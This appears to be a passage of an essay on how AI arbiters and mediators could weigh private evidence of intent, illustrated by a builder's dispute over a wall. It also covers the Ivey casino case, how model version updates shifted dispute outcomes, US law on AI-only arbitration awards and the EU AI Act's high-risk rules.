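Some people would reject any calculation that puts a price on privacy. The amount Ben would accept depends partly on how badly he needs money. If he cannot pay his rent, he might agree to $50, and his privacy would then count for a tenth as much as a richer builder's. His answer also depends on how the question is worded, since people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. Nobody is proposing to pay Leo his $400, so although Ana may gain more than he loses, he is still worse off because of a quarrel that has nothing to do with him.

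These are good reasons not to let an arbiter set a price on each person's privacy case by case. They are weaker objections to using rough figures to choose a general rule, such as one that protects family messages in small disputes. Everyone would then have the same protection whatever their income, and would know about it before writing anything, which is the kind of certainty the Supreme Court wanted for patients.

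But an arbiter can also do harm by refusing to look at private evidence of intent. If Ben knew what Ana wanted, he cheated her, and an arbiter that doesn't check may order her to pay him anyway. Scalia wrote in *Jaffee* that the new privilege would lead to "occasional injustice", and that injustice falls on someone other than the person whose privacy is protected. Refusing to look also helps dishonest people most, because they have the most to hide.

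Ben could still file any message that helped him. American federal courts limit this kind of selection by letting the other side introduce any other statement that should, in fairness, be considered with the first. An arbiter could adopt the same rule. If Ben filed one text to Leo about Ana's wall, Ana could then see the rest of the texts to Leo about it.

Letting Ben choose whether to hand over his messages, but treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, would put pressure on almost everybody to hand theirs over. Suppose 60 of 100 builders are honest and the other 40 all refuse. If 30 of the honest ones hand over their messages, 40 of the 70 who refuse are dishonest, or 57%. Refusing now looks suspicious, so more honest builders hand theirs over. Once 50 of them have done so, 80% of those who still refuse are dishonest. The last ten honest builders may want to protect a marriage or keep a brother's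 illness private, but the arbiter cannot distinguish them from the cheats.

The arbiter can prevent this by drawing no conclusion when someone refuses to hand over a whole phone. But it could fairly draw one if Ben refused to show three messages about the wall even after it offered to let him black out the sentence about the clinic.

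## Mixed standards and who may choose among them

Whether an arbiter needs Ben's three messages about the wall depends on the standard it applies. A mixed standard can judge part of a dispute by appearance and part by intent. Courts have long used some mixed standards. Others adapt ordinary court procedure to an arbiter that can read everything on a phone in minutes, and there is little evidence yet of how these would work with an AI system.

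### Words first, knowledge second

The most familiar mixed standard comes from contract law, which reads words as a reasonable person would unless the other side knew that the speaker meant something else. If Ana and her builder, Ben, dispute whether her text ordered him to rebuild a wall, an AI arbiter should first ask whether a reasonable builder would have read it that way. It should ask whether Ben knew that she meant something else only if the answer is yes.

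This order keeps many disputes away from private messages. If the outward reading favours the customer in 60 of 100 disputes, the arbiter has to infer what the builder knew in at most 40. But in those 40, the customer can win only by alleging that the builder knew what she meant, so nearly every customer will allege it. The exception could then apply so often that the rule has little effect. An arbiter could prevent this by applying the exception only when it is at least 80% likely that the builder knew, which would leave Ben with his $9,000. However, the ordinary civil standard is only "more likely than not", so the arbiter would need permission to raise it.

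### The gambler who thought he was honest

English law tests dishonesty by asking first what a person knew and then what ordinary people would think of someone who acted as he did with that knowledge. Lord Hughes (2017) explained the test in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords*. Mr Ivey, a professional gambler, was playing Punto Banco at a London casino in August 2012. This card game is normally one of pure chance, and the casino has an advantage of a little over 1%.

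The pattern on the backs of some of the casino's cards ran a fraction of a millimetre closer to one long edge than to the other. Ivey's partner, Cheung Yin Sun, pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn certain cards round for luck. As a result, the sevens, eights and nines faced one way and the rest faced the other. Ivey asked to keep the same cards, and a machine shuffled them without turning any round. He could then see before he bet whether the next card was a seven, eight or nine, which gave him an advantage of about 6.5% if he played perfectly. He won about £7.7 million. The casino refused to pay, and he sued.

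The trial judge accepted that Ivey had told the truth about what he did and was genuinely convinced that it wasn't cheating. Ivey still lost, because his contract with the casino included an unwritten term that neither side would cheat, and the Supreme Court held that he had cheated regardless of what he believed.

That was enough to decide the case, but the court also changed the test for dishonesty. Since 1982 English juries had asked whether ordinary people would think the defendant's conduct dishonest, and then whether the defendant must have realised that they would. Lord Hughes objected that the second question made a conviction less likely the more warped the defendant's own standards were. Under the new test, as the UK Supreme Court summarised it, a court first finds out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary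 decent people. The Law Gazette reported that the belief has to be genuine but need not be reasonable. So a visitor who rides a bus without paying is not dishonest if he believes it is free, as buses are in his own country.

An AI arbiter could split these steps between two separate sessions of a model. The first would list what Ben knew and believed, including whether he thought Ana owed him the money. The second would receive only that list and assess whether ordinary decent people would call his bill dishonest. A platform could use surveys to check the second session's answers, but not the first's.

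But decent people disagree. One of the three judges in the Court of Appeal would have ruled for Ivey, because she thought cheating required dishonesty under the old test. A model that always gives the majority's answer could call a builder dishonest for something that four people in ten would accept.

### Keeping intent for penalties

An arbiter could use outward tests to decide who compensates whom, and consider intent only when somebody asks for a punishment. It would first settle the price of the wall and the payment for the pipe. If Ana also wanted Ben to pay extra damages, or wanted a platform to remove him, the arbiter would consider Ben's intent in a second stage. It would tell him exactly what Ana accused him of and require a probability well above 50% that the accusation was true.

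A dishonest builder, however, keeps his gain unless the second stage catches him. If Ben knew that Ana wanted plaster, the outward test may still give him $8,100 that he should not have. If a cautious arbiter catches half of the builders who do this, the penalty has to exceed $16,200 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and any honest builder whom the arbiter wrongly condemns has to pay it too. Contract law's exception for known mistakes requires no such penalty, because the builder never gets the $8,100.

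### Limits on when and where an arbiter looks

Some rules keep the legal test but limit what the arbiter may look into. For example, the arbiter could ignore intent until a party raises it. Judges in English-speaking countries mostly work this way in civil cases, since they decide the issues that the parties put to them. A developer would have to make the model wait for Ana's allegation before estimating what Ben knew, because an estimate it had already written could affect how it read her text.

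The people who most need this rule may not know enough to use it. Ana has never seen Ben's texts to Leo, so she may not suspect that Ben knew what she wanted. A lawyer would routinely raise the point for her. The platform could ask every claimant whether the other side knew what they meant, but that question would prompt accusations that claimants would not otherwise have considered.

Another rule would let the arbiter infer intent only from the submitted record. The American Arbitration Association's system has the same limit. The arbiter would not search the web, use its memory of Ben's other disputes or demand his phone. For each inference, it should cite the message it relied on and list who had seen it at the time.

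This protects people like Leo, but it favours whoever holds the evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a customer of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, who disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. One AI model ruled for the customer, but a newer version ruled for Lemon on the ground that the customer still had to prove the claim, even against a weak defence. Customers can rarely prove that they did not approve a charge, whereas a payment company should have a record of who did. An arbiter limited to the submitted record should therefore count a missing document against a party if only that party could have it and any honest business would keep it.

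The arbiter could ask the parties what they understood instead of silently inferring it. It might ask both sides, before either saw the other's answer, "What did you think the job was, and what made you think so?" If it was still inclined to find that Ben knew what Ana wanted, it would show him the evidence and let him reply. He might settle something the record left unclear, for example by saying that he knew she expected plaster but thought she had left the decision to him. That could change what she owes, as the racehorse trainer's case suggests.

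Ben can lie, and models are poor at spotting lies, so the arbiter should look for details it can check. If Ben says he ordered bricks only after inspecting a crack, he should have a dated receipt and perhaps a photograph. Asking can bring out facts that a person had left out, as it did with Ivey, who freely described his method at the trial after omitting it when he spoke to the casino.

### Inferences that stay in mediation

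The last option would let an AI mediator use inferred intent to help people settle, but bar it from any verdict if they fail. The mediator might tell Ana and Ben that the record leaves a 70% chance that Ben knew what she meant. If they both treated that as her chance of winning, a settlement on the odds would be

**0.7 × $900 + 0.3 × $9,000 = $3,330**

The barrier undermines this offer, because an inference that cannot affect the verdict gives a dishonest party little reason to compromise. If the verdict will ignore what Ben knew, and a reasonable builder would have rebuilt the wall, Ben can expect $9,000. He has little reason to accept $3,330 unless he wants to end the quarrel quickly or cares what Ana's neighbours think of him. But if the barrier leaks, Ben would be unwise to tell the mediator anything that might hurt him later.

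Whether the barrier can hold inside one system depends partly on how developers build it. Telling a model to forget what it has read is the weakest method, given how poorly the model tested by Ebead and colleagues kept information secret. A better method is to start a new session that receives only the submitted record and has no access to the mediation. This gives software an advantage over a human mediator who later decides the same case, because people cannot erase their memories.

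A new session still leaves two problems. The model can draw the same inference again from the same record, so the developers have to bar it from considering the question as well as from using its earlier answer. Ana also remembers the mediation, so if Ben mentioned there that he had texted Leo about the job, she now knows which messages to ask for.

The developers could test for leaks by having the arbiter decide the same disputes several hundred times, with and without the mediation file in the system. If Ana won 20% of the time without it and 35% with it, the barrier would have failed. The parties could not run this test, so someone independent should run it.

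### The wall dispute under each option

The table assumes that a reasonable builder would have read Ana's text as an order to rebuild the wall. The record supports a 70% chance that Ben knew she meant plaster and about a 50% chance that he was dishonest. Nobody has filed his texts to Leo. The options that only limit the inquiry use contract law's exception for known meaning as their test. Ben pays the neighbour $2,000 for the pipe in every case, because he should have used a detector whatever he intended.

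| Option | Who pays for the wall | What the arbiter inferred | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward meaning unless Ben knew better | Ana, $900 | 70% chance that Ben knew | Ben, and Leo if the arbiter asks for the texts |
| Knowledge first, then ordinary honesty | Ana, $9,000, as dishonesty is unproved | About 50% chance that Ben was dishonest | Ben, including his motives and what he thought he was owed |
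| Outward test for compensation, intent for penalties | Ana, $9,000, and Ben pays no penalty | Nothing, unless Ana asks for a penalty | Nobody at first, then Ben |
| Intent only if a party raises it | Ana, $9,000 if she stays silent and $900 if she raises it | Nothing, or the 70% chance | Nobody, or Ben |
| Submitted record only | Ana, $900 | 70% chance that Ben knew | Ana, Ben and anyone named in what they filed |
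| Asking the parties | Ana, $900, or $9,000 if Ben shows that she left the choice to him | Whether Ben's answer fits the record | Ben, mostly in his own words |
| Inferred intent in mediation only | Ana, about $3,330 if they settle on the odds and $9,000 if they do not | 70% chance that Ben knew, during mediation only | Ben, to the mediator and perhaps to Ana |

The first two rows differ because Ana can win on the price without proving that Ben was dishonest. The test in *Ivey* suits an accusation of cheating, but an arbiter that used it to set prices would make honest customers prove more than they should have to.

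The same record could come from a dishonest builder or an honest one. If Ben texted Leo that the customer wanted plaster but would never know, every $9,000 result rewards a cheat. If he sent no such text and honestly misunderstood Ana, every $900 result takes $8,100 from an honest man. Only more evidence can show which is true, and every option except the first excludes that evidence, delays it or leaves the parties to provide it.

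### Who has the authority to choose

A judge may not choose from this table according to what seems fair. The law of contract, negligence or crime sets the test, and the rules of procedure determine most of the rest.

Arbitrators must also apply the governing law, but the parties have more control over what that is. They can usually choose a country's law, and they can authorise the arbitrator to decide *ex aequo et bono*, meaning by what is fair and good instead of by strict law. The United Nations' model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted, allows this only if the parties expressly agree. Without that agreement, an AI arbitrator that split the $8,100 evenly because a compromise seemed fair would exceed its authority.

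Ana and Ben could also write a combination into their arbitration agreement, for example that the arbiter will read only what they file and will show each of them any evidence against them before relying on it. The Quebec ruling suggests that such promises about procedure are easier to enforce than promises about the legal test. An arbitrator who read Ben's phone in breach of the agreement would risk having the award set aside, but one who misapplied the rule on known mistakes probably would not. The agreement cannot bind the neighbour or stop a prosecutor from charging Ben with fraud.

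A mediator needs no authority to prefer one standard, because it imposes nothing, but it must describe the law accurately. If it told Ana that Ben's knowledge could never matter, she might agree to pay $7,000 for a wall that a court would have priced at $900.

A platform writes its own rules, within the limits of consumer and data-protection law, and most users accept them without reading them. The platform may also have a stake in the result. A site that earns its fees from builders might prefer a standard under which builders usually win, and it could get the same effect less visibly by choosing a model that tends to favor them.

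### Choosing a model as one would an arbitrator

Businesses spend a lot of time and money choosing arbitrators, because different people decide the same case differently. Wolters Kluwer reports in the article about Lemon's customers that different models do too. The researchers gave models 99 of the exchange's disputes, with the instructions and rules that human jurors had received.

| Model | Disputes won by the customer, out of 99 |
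|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

Opus 4.7's results were closer to the human jurors' than ChatGPT's were. Opus 4.8 agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 disputes. Of the eleven disputes where the result changed, ten moved in the company's favour. Chance is a poor explanation for this, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time.

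The newer version had in effect applied a different standard. It was stricter about what customers had to prove, and it interpreted ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. Many legal systems interpret unclear standard terms against the business that wrote them. A platform could therefore change who wins disputes by installing an update, without changing its published rules.

The article recommends lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a right to object, and panels of several models. Its authors all hold positions at Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with panels of jurors, so they have a stake in the recommendation of panels. A panel cancels out its members' leanings only if the members lean in different directions. On these figures, customers would have won between four and seven times under a majority vote of the three models, far fewer than under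 Opus 4.7 alone.

Naming a version in the contract would help until the developer withdrew that version. The service's operator could also re-decide a fixed set of old disputes before each update and tell users if the results changed. If the company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%, as it did here, customers would have good reason to object.

### Awards made by AI alone in the United States

If the parties choose an AI model with no human arbitrator, the winner may have trouble collecting. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that a court cannot do this for an award that AI made alone. American courts usually give the words of a statute the meaning they had when Congress passed it, and in 1925 an arbitrator was a person. The Act also allows courts to cancel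 awards for "corruption", "partiality" or "misconduct", which are easier to attribute to people than to programs.

The law professor Imre Szalai takes the opposite view. Merchants who wanted quick settlements drafted the Act, and Szalai thinks its flexible idea of arbitration should cover an AI that both sides have knowingly chosen. Evans replies that a contract to settle a dispute by coin toss may be binding, but the toss is still not an arbitration. He relies on *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for cancelling or changing an award. The case supports his argument less than he suggests, because the Act lists those grounds but does not define an arbitrator. His argument from what "arbitrator" meant in 1925 is stronger. It would exclude even a program that judged better than people, so he doesn't need his further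 claim that models only simulate judgment about what is reasonable or in good faith.

Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, agrees that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but thinks each state may decide whether to allow AI arbitration. He expects businesses to want it. Many already require customers and workers to arbitrate, and since 2019 some have faced thousands of separate claims at once, each with its own arbitrator's fee. A customer who accepts an AI arbiter by clicking "I agree" has hardly chosen it. Evans wants Congress to require specific consent, with a clear warning that a program will decide.

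American courts have not settled the question. A related one came up in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, where the claimant said that a human arbitrator had let AI do the arbitrator's work. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the claimant's argument that the contract gave the decision to "a neutral arbitrator". His evidence included ChatGPT's opinion that one paragraph of the award looked like the work of AI, which is very weak evidence. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without reaching the argument. It found no question of federal law and less than the required $75,000 at stake, according to Bloomberg Government. Ana and Ben's dispute is also far too small, so they would probably have to go to a state court.

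Without a confirmed award, Ana could still sue Ben for breaking his promise to accept the result. That would take longer and give him another chance to argue that the agreement was unfair.

Awards that a person makes with AI's help are safer. Evans would ask whether the arbitrator really reviewed the draft, had the expertise and evidence to assess it, was free to reject it and took responsibility for it. He thinks the American Arbitration Association's system passes this test. An arbitrator who sees only "70% likely that Ben knew" would not pass, because properly reviewing that finding requires seeing the messages behind the number.

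The parties can seldom tell whether such a review took place. Invented citations exposed the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance without such mistakes. An institution could help by giving the parties the AI's draft along with the final award.

### The EU's high-risk rules

European Union law approaches the question through product safety. The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. These uses include helping courts to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and doing similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settlement outside the courts).

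The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the second group covers only procedures with legal effects for the parties. A tool that helps an arbitrator write a binding award is therefore high-risk, while a tool for a mediator is not if the outcome is a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. A procedure also counts if its result binds only one side, such as the trader in some consumer schemes. The list does not cover software that the parties' own lawyers use.

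A system that only transcribes hearings or sorts evidence by date is also not high-risk. A system would be high-risk if it estimated for an arbitrator what Ben knew or how a reasonable builder would have read Ana's text, because it would be interpreting facts in both cases. These rules therefore give developers no reason to prefer either standard.

In an example about courts, the European Commission says that regulators should assess linked functions together if their joint output may influence a decision. By the same reasoning, a mediation tool that passed its inferences to an AI arbitrator would probably count as part of a high-risk system, while one that did not share them might not. That would give developers a reason to build a real barrier between mediation and verdict.

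These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this part of the list. The stated reasons are delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. National regulators, not the EU's AI Office, will supervise AI in the administration of justice, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Separate amendments from 2025 require consumer dispute bodies to tell people when they use automated means to decide, and give people a right to ask for human review of the outcome.

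The postponement also widens an exemption. A private company that launches an AI arbitrator before December 2027 has to comply only if it later makes significant changes to the system's design. Companies may argue that replacing one version of a model with the next is routine maintenance. In the Lemon experiment, that kind of replacement changed the winner in 11 of 99 disputes, which is a good reason for regulators to treat it as significant.
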